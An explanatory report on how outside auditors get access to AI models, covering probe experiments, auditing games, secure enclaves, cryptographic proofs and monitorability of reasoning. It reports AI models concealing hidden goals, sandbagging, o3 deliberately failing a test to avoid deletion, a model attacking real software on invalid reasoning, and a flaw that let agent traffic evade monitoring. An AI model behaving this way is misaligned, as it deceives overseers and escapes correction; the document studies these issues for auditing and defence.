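In the experiments, a small neural network called a probe plays the auditor. It receives whatever the access level reveals about the audited model and has to answer the audit question. The researchers already know the true answer, so they can train the probe on some examples and score it on others. They then vary three things together: the access level $\ell$, the number of queries $n$, and the number of parameters in the probe, $p$, which stands for computing power. Let $P(\ell, n, p)$ be the best score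 that any of their probe designs reaches with those resources. All the combinations with

$$P(\ell, n, p) = c$$

form a curve of equally good audits, like a contour line on a map. If one curve joins "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can trade one for the other. If no number of extra queries gets a shallow auditor onto the curve, there is no trade to make.

**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate how much more often a model says yes to one group than to another:

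$$\Delta = \left|\Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=1) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=0)\right|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $A$ marks the group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each. They rewarded the gap in some and penalised it in others so that its size varied widely. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the model's responses and was scored on its average error. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

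The weak effect of access is unsurprising, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs and the auditor's problem is sampling error. With 50 queries per group, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to $\sqrt{0.25/50 + 0.25/50} = 0.10$, and halving that takes four times as many queries. The effect of computing power is less convincing. An auditor who subtracted one rate from the other would need almost no computing power, whereas the probe had to learn the task from examples. With 100 queries, the probe's input was so long that the smallest versions had one neuron per layer.

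**Misreported answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's query. The probe had to distinguish these responses from honest ones across 1,500 small classifiers. The score was AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

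Access mattered most here. A probe that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it plausibly keeps information that later layers have lost. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

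Together, these steps give an average of about 0.69, which is far too low to accuse a developer over a single answer, although the average includes probes that were trained on only one query per model and barely beat chance. The result also depends on how good the deception is. Goyal and colleagues made the false answers hard to spot. When they tried a cruder substitution, the raw score alone detected it almost perfectly. They did not test a developer who also fakes the internal numbers, which they expect to be harder than faking an output.

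**Lies.** The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench*, a dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. This table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

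| Labelled transcripts | Reply text only | Plus word probabilities | Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | Plus five deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the benefit of access comes from one hidden layer. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scores 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035.

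The results differ widely between models, however, which the averages don't show. On Mistral, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scores higher (0.88) than one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.85), so data could replace access. On Gemma, both score 0.93. On Qwen, the auditor without hidden layers scores only 0.88, against 0.98 for the other. A regulator who used Gemma to work out how many transcripts make up for having no hidden layers, then applied that number to Qwen, would leave the auditor much worse off than intended.

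Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on three kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. In the first, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question from a user who states a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it normally gives. In the third, it describes its own character falsely. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than chance. More training data slightly lowered scores on the new lies on average, and access to hidden layers did the same on the multiple-choice lies.

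A likely reason is that the audited model had processed the instruction to deceive before it replied. Its hidden layers could therefore contain traces of that instruction, and a probe could score well by detecting them without learning anything about lying in general. I would not take the 0.98 as a sign that one hidden layer is enough to catch a model that lies without being told to.

### What small simulated auditors can show

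The experiments show that no single access level suits every audit. Audits for fairness gaps and audits for misreported answers gave opposite results on models of the same size and shape, so the difference must come mostly from what the auditor is looking for.

The scores are weaker evidence that a given resource is useless, because each is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. A better probe might get more out of the same information. "Computing power" here means a probe of at most 200,000 parameters, whereas a real auditor would be more likely to use computing power to retrain the model or to run AI agents that question it for days. The probes also couldn't follow up a suspicious answer with a better question, and they needed labelled examples. An auditor of a new model rarely has a few hundred confirmed lies to train a probe on.

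The highest access level in the study was hidden activations. The study didn't include access to weights, fine-tuning, or outside-the-box material such as training data, documents and logs, so much of the access Casper and colleagues asked for is still untested by this method.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games come closer to a real investigation. One team trains a model with a secret flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data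 succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface did not.

This is often cited as evidence for white-box access, but it is one loss by one team, and teams differ in skill. Weights and training data were also provided together, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a partial answer, because AI agents can replay the game many times without remembering the solution. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Two kinds of tool were key to winning. Interpretability tools, which translate activations into something a person can read, need white-box access, and a search engine for the training data needs outside-the-box access. The agents were developed on this same game, so the percentages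 may overstate their ability.

Another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. An outside evaluator often has just one model to examine, so to keep the conditions realistic, the researchers did not let the auditors compare suspect models with one another. The auditors could compare them only with a weaker model they knew to be harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

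*AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of making up citations. An investigator agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

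Black-box tools helped most. They had a second AI model write many varied prompts, then let the audited model continue a piece of raw text (58.0% success), had it write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%), or forced the first words of its reply (51.6%). White-box tools did worse. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models with the strongest training against confessing. One tool altered activations to make the model more honest, and success fell to 22.3%, partly because models "confessed" to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads.

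Which tools helped depended on the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. A white-box tool that breaks activations into readable features raised that to 8, and forcing the first words of replies raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it kept inventing users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

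Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing agent often failed to use evidence it already had. In one case, the audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only fitted the tests. Output from a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The value of access therefore depends on how well the auditor can use it, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same tools.

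*AuditBench* does not support limiting auditors to the access that the public has. Ordinary chatbot users usually can't make a model continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation, so an auditor would need a special interface from the developer. The agents also never saw the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier game. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had planted all these behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than flaws that arise naturally.

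Outside-the-box access can also make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how hard it is to tell a test from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The model's rate of cheating on its task didn't change significantly, so in this case the added realism mainly gave more reason to trust the result.

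### Three proposed access levels

Rules on access are vague. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to give each of these standards a concrete meaning. Each level includes everything in the one before. These levels differ from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade the whole audit.

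| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of the safety filters | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the auditor's own objective |
| **Information** | System prompt, outline of training topics, list and performance of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Tool configurations and settings, detailed account of internal test methods | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
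| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Might suit** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1 gives an auditor more access than an ordinary customer gets. A public chatbot may fail to answer a question about pathogens because it lacks the information or because a filter stopped it from answering. An auditor who can switch the filter off can tell which.

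Charnock and colleagues compared these levels with what companies had disclosed by January 2026. The clearest shortfall was in time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though even AL1 calls for four weeks. In less than a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. Evaluators also received little information. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, which is much less informative than seeing those results.

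In other respects, some developers had already gone beyond AL1. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses. Nobody appeared to have tried giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model. Practice has been changing since then, and Anthropic and others have discussed having evaluators work inside a company. But access can still be narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators of the OpenAI intrusion could not query the main model involved.

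Charnock and colleagues think that different aspects of access generally can't replace one another. For instance, a hidden trigger is very hard to find with queries, even if the auditor has all the documents. But Goyal and colleagues found that resources can sometimes replace one another. Both seem right about their own cases. More queries give a better estimate of an average, such as a fairness gap, but may never hit a rare trigger. An access rule should therefore specify the question the auditor has to answer, and then set model access, information, queries and time together.

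### The developers' case for less access

Developers worry most about leaks. Grey-box access to log-probabilities, the model's scores for possible next words, can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in some circumstances let someone reconstruct the weights. An auditor given a version without safety training could misuse it, for example to help with a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Cen and colleagues think the training procedure is the most sensitive item because it is the most likely to expose trade secrets. They also warn that companies may invest less in new systems if they fear losing their advantage through an audit.

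Company staff also have to set up secure access and answer the auditor's questions, often just before a release, when they are busiest. A 20-day audit can delay the launch, or the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, and the auditor ends up testing a version that nobody uses.

Some of the evidence supports the developers. An auditor who only wants to measure a fairness gap has little use for hidden layers, and in the lie-detection task most of the deeper layers added 0.01 or less. A company could reasonably ask why it should hand over everything when one layer does nearly as well. But the layer that helped most in detecting lies was the one nearest the output, while catching misreported answers also required the one nearest the input. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong therefore can't tell in advance which layers to request.

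In response to concerns about leaks, Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because AI companies regularly hire from one another. Like Charnock and colleagues, they also argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to an acceptable level.

Whether to limit queries is harder to decide. Cen and colleagues suggest that a cap may be appropriate, because someone with enough queries could in theory reconstruct the whole model. But an auditor who accepts shallower access would want more queries in return, and a developer that restricts both rules out that trade. The auditor also cannot easily work out what a fair trade would be. The method of Goyal and colleagues requires someone to try every access level on the model and compare the results with known answers, and only the developer can do that for a closed frontier model.

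## How can auditors be given access safely?

Deep access risks exposing model weights, trade secrets and often users' personal data to outsiders. Companies cite these risks when they refuse access, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that the resulting impasse has stalled credible oversight.

Auditors have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, they can end up in training data, and later models will score well for the wrong reason. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict in terms of sets. In slightly simplified notation, let $P_D$ be what the developer wants to keep private and $R_A$ what the auditor needs to know. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

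$$P_D \cap R_A \neq \varnothing$$

The problem is mutual if the developer also needs something the auditor wants to hide ($P_A \cap R_D \neq \varnothing$). For example, the developer may want to see an auditor's code before giving it access to the weights. A good design shrinks these overlaps by giving each side something narrower than it first asked for. An auditor measuring a fairness gap, for instance, needs only a few totals, not a copy of the model.

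### Working on the company's premises

The oldest solution is to have auditors work where the confidential material is kept. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how an AI company could do this. The company would vet the auditors, give them company devices and a separate room, limit their accounts to what the audit covers, log their activity, and screen whatever they want to take away. Patent litigation already works this way. Experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, can't take copies, and have every inspection logged.

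These rules protect files better than they protect knowledge, because auditors remember what they read and may overhear things outside their remit. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a waiting period before an auditor can join a competitor. Brundage and colleagues propose showing some material only to part of the audit team, or having an AI model summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

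Being on site makes it easier to follow up on surprises. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

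The auditor still has to trust that the company is showing its real systems and complete data. METR reports, for example, that the investigation of OpenAI's agents was planned as a two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, first to clarify how it had built the datasets and later, because their second report had noted gaps, to supply a fuller set of transcripts. According to Redwood Research, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

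On-site review does little to protect the auditor's own secrets, since the company can see whatever the auditor types into its computers. It also takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. It is still new at frontier AI companies. The visits to Anthropic and OpenAI were short and limited in scope, although the heads of both companies have since committed to hosting outside evaluators.

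### Interfaces built for testing

An auditor can also work remotely through an interface that runs analyses on the model without giving the auditor the weights. The company opens a temporary account, enables only the functions the audit needs, and records how the auditor uses them. Most black-box tests of frontier models already use a remote interface.

The model behind the interface should stay the same throughout the audit and remain available after the company replaces it. In earlier work on access levels, Charnock and colleagues explain that this lets other people repeat a test and stops a developer from reporting only its best runs. The company also shouldn't store the prompts for training or add filters partway through the test, and its usage limits should allow enough queries for a statistically useful result.

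An auditor who can reach a model only through the company's interface can verify very little of this. A contract can forbid the company to log prompts, but it can't prove that the company complied. Bucknall and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, because running the fully secret version through a company's interface would have risked exposing it.

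A custom interface also limits the questions auditors can ask. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, points out that if every auditor wants something different, the company has to keep hiring engineers to extend the interface. OpenMined proposes letting auditors write their own questions as code.

### Sending the question to the data

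Suppose a lender uses a private model to decide on loans, and an auditor wants to know whether it approves two ethnic groups at different rates. The lender holds the applications but doesn't record ethnicity. A statistics agency does have that information. With a remote query, the audit would go like this:

1. The lender puts the model and the applications on a server it controls, and the agency adds each applicant's group.
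2. The auditor downloads mock data, which consists of invented records with the same columns as the real ones.
3. Using the mock data, the auditor writes a program that runs the model on every application and returns only the number of applicants and approvals in each group.
4. The lender and the agency read the program and approve it.
5. The server runs the program on the real records, and the auditor downloads the totals.

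If the model approves 620 of 1,000 people in one group and 540 of 1,000 in the other, the approval rates differ by 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08. The standard error is about 0.022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor learns this without seeing the model or any of the applications.

But the lender can see the auditor's method and refuse awkward questions. The auditor has no proof that the server used the real model, and the agency has to trust the lender with the ethnic data.

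Query answers can also reveal private information. If one approved query returns 620 approvals out of 1,000 applicants, and a second leaves out one applicant and returns 619 out of 999, the auditor knows that this person got a loan. Reviewers therefore have to consider queries together, which takes skilled people's time. OpenMined has run pilots of its software, PySyft, with several large technology companies. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

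### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave removes much of the need to trust whoever runs the server. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the parties can check what it will do with their data before they send any:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret into the chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
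2. As each layer of software loads, the computer takes its hash (the short fingerprint used in tamper-evident logs). The chip signs a report containing all the hashes.
3. Each party checks the signature against the certificate. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report.
4. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If the software is open and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and confirm the hash.
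5. The parties send their encrypted data and approve the code. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

This process is called attestation. In the loan example, it changes what the parties can see:

| | Remote query on the lender's server | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender** | Its model and applications, the ethnic data, the auditor's program and the totals | Its model and applications, and the program |
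| **Agency** | Its ethnic data and the program | Its ethnic data and the program |
| **Auditor** | Mock data, the program and the totals | Mock data, the program, the totals, and a signed report of which software ran |

The parties decide in advance whether the lender also gets the totals from the enclave. They may also want to hide some of their code, even though everyone has to approve it. Trask and colleagues suggest that hidden passages should be able to call only functions from an agreed list. These functions, such as one that adds two arrays, can't send data out of the enclave.

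In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test of this approach on a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model on hazard prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

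The testers still had to trust Google quite a lot. They couldn't inspect some of the proprietary code that ran the model, because replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system, and Google's own service verified the chip's report. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, disclose the technical gaps and leave them for future work.

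Published overheads vary enormously, mostly because the hardware differs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran a small model in an enclave on ordinary processors. A year later, the think tank Pour Demain tested a much larger model in enclaves on GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives the results of that test, and was published on the website of Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves.

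| Source | Model | Comparison | Extra cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Enclave against the same kind of processor without one | 2.2 times the cost per token |
| Schnabl and colleagues | The same | Enclave on a processor against an ordinary GPU | About 48 times the cost per token |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight GPUs with and without enclave protection | 6.7% more time |
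| McCann-Sayles and Verma | The same | As above, with a tool that reads activations | 33.4% more time |

The last figure is higher because data is encrypted between the main processor and the GPU. Normally the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations and needs only one instruction for each token. The tool turns this recording off, so many more encrypted messages pass between the two. But the tool is slow even without an enclave. In one set of timings, it lengthened a run from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and adding the enclave lengthened it to 2.168 seconds. The extra computing time now looks like a weak reason to refuse white-box tests in an enclave.

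The bigger burden is on people's time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. Even with everybody on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, and only 71 seconds went on moving data and computing. A real audit would also need legal agreements and far more code review.

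**Security.** *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the enclave hardware ready for production, but says somebody still has to build and test the layer that would let auditors use instruments on a model's internals. Even the claim about the hardware needs some caution. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a review of an enclave system for processing private messages found 28 problems, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, holds that enclave technology can't secure a whole system on its own.

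Running an audit on chips from several makers only partly helps. Schnabl and colleagues note that people could then choose which chip's report to trust, but one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the test questions.

Enclaves work well for a fixed test that the parties can agree on in advance. An investigator who keeps changing the question would need a new approval each time, and would probably learn more by working on site.

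### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in hardware. The developer first makes a commitment to its model by publishing

$$C = H(W, r)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $W$ the weights and $r$ a secret random number. The commitment hides the weights, but the developer can't later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, anyone could hash a public model to see whether the company was secretly using it.

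When the auditor sends an input $x$ and gets back an output $y$, the developer adds a zero-knowledge proof of the following statement:

$$\text{“I know } W \text{ and } r \text{ such that } H(W,r)=C \text{ and } f_W(x)=y\text{”}$$

Here $f_W$ is the model with weights $W$. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications, then produces a proof that every step is right. The auditor can check the proof using only $C$, $x$ and $y$, and learns nothing else about the weights.

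The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but doesn't have to trust a chip maker. In this basic form the developer still sees the auditor's inputs, so the method doesn't keep a test set secret. The main obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave approach, and Charnock and colleagues think that both technologies need to become more efficient on large computations before auditors can rely on them at scale. A small credit-scoring model is a more realistic candidate than a frontier model. Commitments already take little computation, and a company could publish one with every release.

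### Is the audited model the one people use?

Even a perfect proof about a model doesn't show that the company deployed it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to submit one version for audit and deploy another, because a cautious version may do better in an audit and a more permissive one may sell better. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about its design. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest company could attach the same ID to two models.

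Schnabl and colleagues have a stronger solution. Their audit enclave publishes a signed record that links the hash of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. The company later offers the model to users from another enclave, which looks up the record, hashes the model it has loaded and stops if the hashes don't match. Each response comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful response could take that statement to a regulator.

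However, the company then has to serve every user from an enclave, so the overhead continues after the audit. The Google pilot had no such step, and nothing in its design ties the weights that AVERI tested to the public Gemini service. A company could reduce this overhead by instead publishing a commitment at the audit and letting an inspector make unannounced visits to check it against the weights on the production servers. These visits would catch a lasting switch but could miss a brief one.

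Matching weights may not be enough either, because system prompts, filters and tools also change behaviour. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design for a funding agency that scores applications with AI. The design aims to let auditors verify that the agency used its declared configuration, while hiding the model's weights and the scoring rubric from applicants who might game them.

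Any change to the weights changes the hash, even if the model behaves almost identically. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave, and could prove that the compressed version came from the original. But it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU, a difference they attribute to the compression and a different context size. Auditors therefore can't assume that a compressed model's audit result applies to the original, even with proof that one was made from the other.

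None of these mechanisms can verify that the auditor asked the right question. In the loan example, the approval ratio is 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. An enclave could certify that result even if the lender had left out applications it rejected at an earlier stage, because attestation covers only the file the lender supplied. As with an incomplete log, finding the missing applicants requires records from outside the lender's control or conversations with people who tried to get a loan.

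## Which choices about the model itself help auditors?

An auditor with access to every weight, log and document can still struggle to judge a model. How much the auditor can learn depends partly on how the developer designed and trained the model, and on which earlier versions the developer kept.

### Simpler models

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a short list of rules: add 3 points for a steady income, subtract 2 for a missed payment, and subtract 2 for a gap in employment of more than six months. An auditor could read the whole model in a minute and would soon notice that the employment gap rule hurts women returning from parental leave. With a large neural network, the auditor would have to suspect the problem and then design a test for it.

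The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of using such models for high-stakes decisions, instead of using an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She argues that a separate explanation only approximates the model, so it can give some applicants a false account of why the lender refused them. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation and drop the model. Rudin also argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as income and payment history.

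Where she is right about accuracy, the main drawback is the effort the developer needs to find a good simple model. Where she is wrong, the lender loses money on worse predictions and turns away some people who would have repaid. Nobody knows how to build a capable language model from a short list of rules, so this option isn't available for frontier systems.

A separate line of work concerns capacity, the range of answer patterns a type of model can reproduce. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines how far the gap in approval rates between two groups could move if a company passes an audit and then switches models. The new model has to give the same answers to the auditor's old questions, because the auditor could ask them again, but it can answer everything else differently.

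If the type of model can fit any pattern of answers, the width of the possible range is

$$D = 2 - (s_1 + s_0)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. The gap can run from −1 to +1, so the widest possible range is 2. An auditor who asks about 10% of each group gets $D = 2 - 0.2 = 1.8$. Even if the audited applicants show no gap at all, the gap among all applicants could later be anywhere from −0.9 to +0.9. The formula depends on how many people the auditor asks about and not on which ones, so no clever way of choosing questions beats random sampling.

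Simpler models leave less room, because the answers already given constrain the rest. Godinot and colleagues tried about 500 configurations of four model types on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of each dataset. The range widened as model capacity rose. On income data for 22,268 people, it was very small for linear models and close to its maximum of 2 for the highest-capacity models. On a dataset of only 395 students, even linear models could be hard to audit. Some of the high-capacity models were decision trees, which people often call interpretable, so choosing an interpretable type of model isn't enough if the model is too large for the amount of data.

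The result applies to black-box audits of a company that is free to switch. If the company has published a cryptographic commitment to its weights and somebody checks the production servers against it, capacity matters much less. Two other remedies work with black-box access:

- **Hide the questions.** *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a way to stop the company from learning which inputs the auditor is examining. If the auditor draws 200 applicants from a pool of 20,000, the company can no longer adjust just those 200 answers and has to make the model fairer across the pool.
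- **Predict the answers.** In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor works out in advance what a plausible model would say. Answers that look fair but resemble no plausible model are then suspicious.

Neither of these remedies prevents cherry-picking, and nor does using a simple model. A developer can train hundreds of models of similar accuracy and keep whichever one suits it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that an auditor who reruns the disclosed code on the disclosed data will get the chosen model again. It suggests that developers register their plan for the model search beforehand, so that an auditor can check the chosen model against it. The developer loses some freedom to change course, but the model needn't be any worse.

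### Readable reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can learn from it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case in which researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. In its reasoning, o3 worked out all the right answers, and it then deliberately failed the test. An auditor who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

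Auditors can also compare the model's reasoning with its answer. In sabotage tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading when compared with its reasoning.

Readable reasoning isn't always faithful, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of the institute's security tests. In simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor could read all of this reasoning and still not know why the model attacked. Other companies' models gave similar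 results.

Models are also becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers agree to some extent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI reported a significant decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

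Developers can make a model's reasoning less useful to auditors by training it to look good. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) similarly warns that safety training may make models better at concealing their reasoning. It is safer to reward the model only for what it does. Auditors can also ask the model follow-up questions, which made models easier to monitor in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*.

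A model could reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and O'Brien cites a warning that competition may push developers in that direction. A developer that keeps to words and its customers give up whatever speed or ability the numbers would bring. Outsiders can't easily tell how large the loss is, because only a company that has trained both kinds of model can compare them. The first company to commit to words also risks losing customers to rivals that don't, which is a good argument for O'Brien's proposal of a verified minimum standard.

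### Internals that auditors can inspect

If the written reasoning is unreliable, an auditor with white-box access can examine the model's activations. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations at one layer into many "features", each ideally representing one concept. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" that were found in Mythos Preview.

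Researchers disagree about how many of these tools auditors need. The usual argument for the tools is that a single neuron seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. If individual neurons turn out to be interpretable after all, auditors could rely less on tools that the audited company trained.

Reading a model's activations can reveal information that never appears in its text. Apollo Research reports that in Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, the rate of written signs that the model recognised a test was 0.8%, while the rate of unwritten signs was 6.5%. An auditor who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these signs.

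Suppressing a model's internal representations can give auditors stronger evidence than reading them, which shows only that they are present. When Anthropic suppressed the representations linked to recognising tests in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This suggests that those representations had been affecting the behaviour, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because suppressing one representation may disturb others.

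Neither method can establish that a model has no hidden problem. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on activations did much worse on new kinds of lie, so a detector may find nothing because it tests for the wrong pattern. For now, interpretability is much better at raising or confirming suspicions than at ruling out problems.

Apollo Research argues that it is harder for training to hide a signal in a model's activations than in its output. This seems plausible, although Apollo is an evaluator and would itself use the access it is arguing for. The advantage could also disappear if a developer trained its model against a detector for that signal. Developers should therefore keep some detectors out of training so that the evidence from them stays useful.

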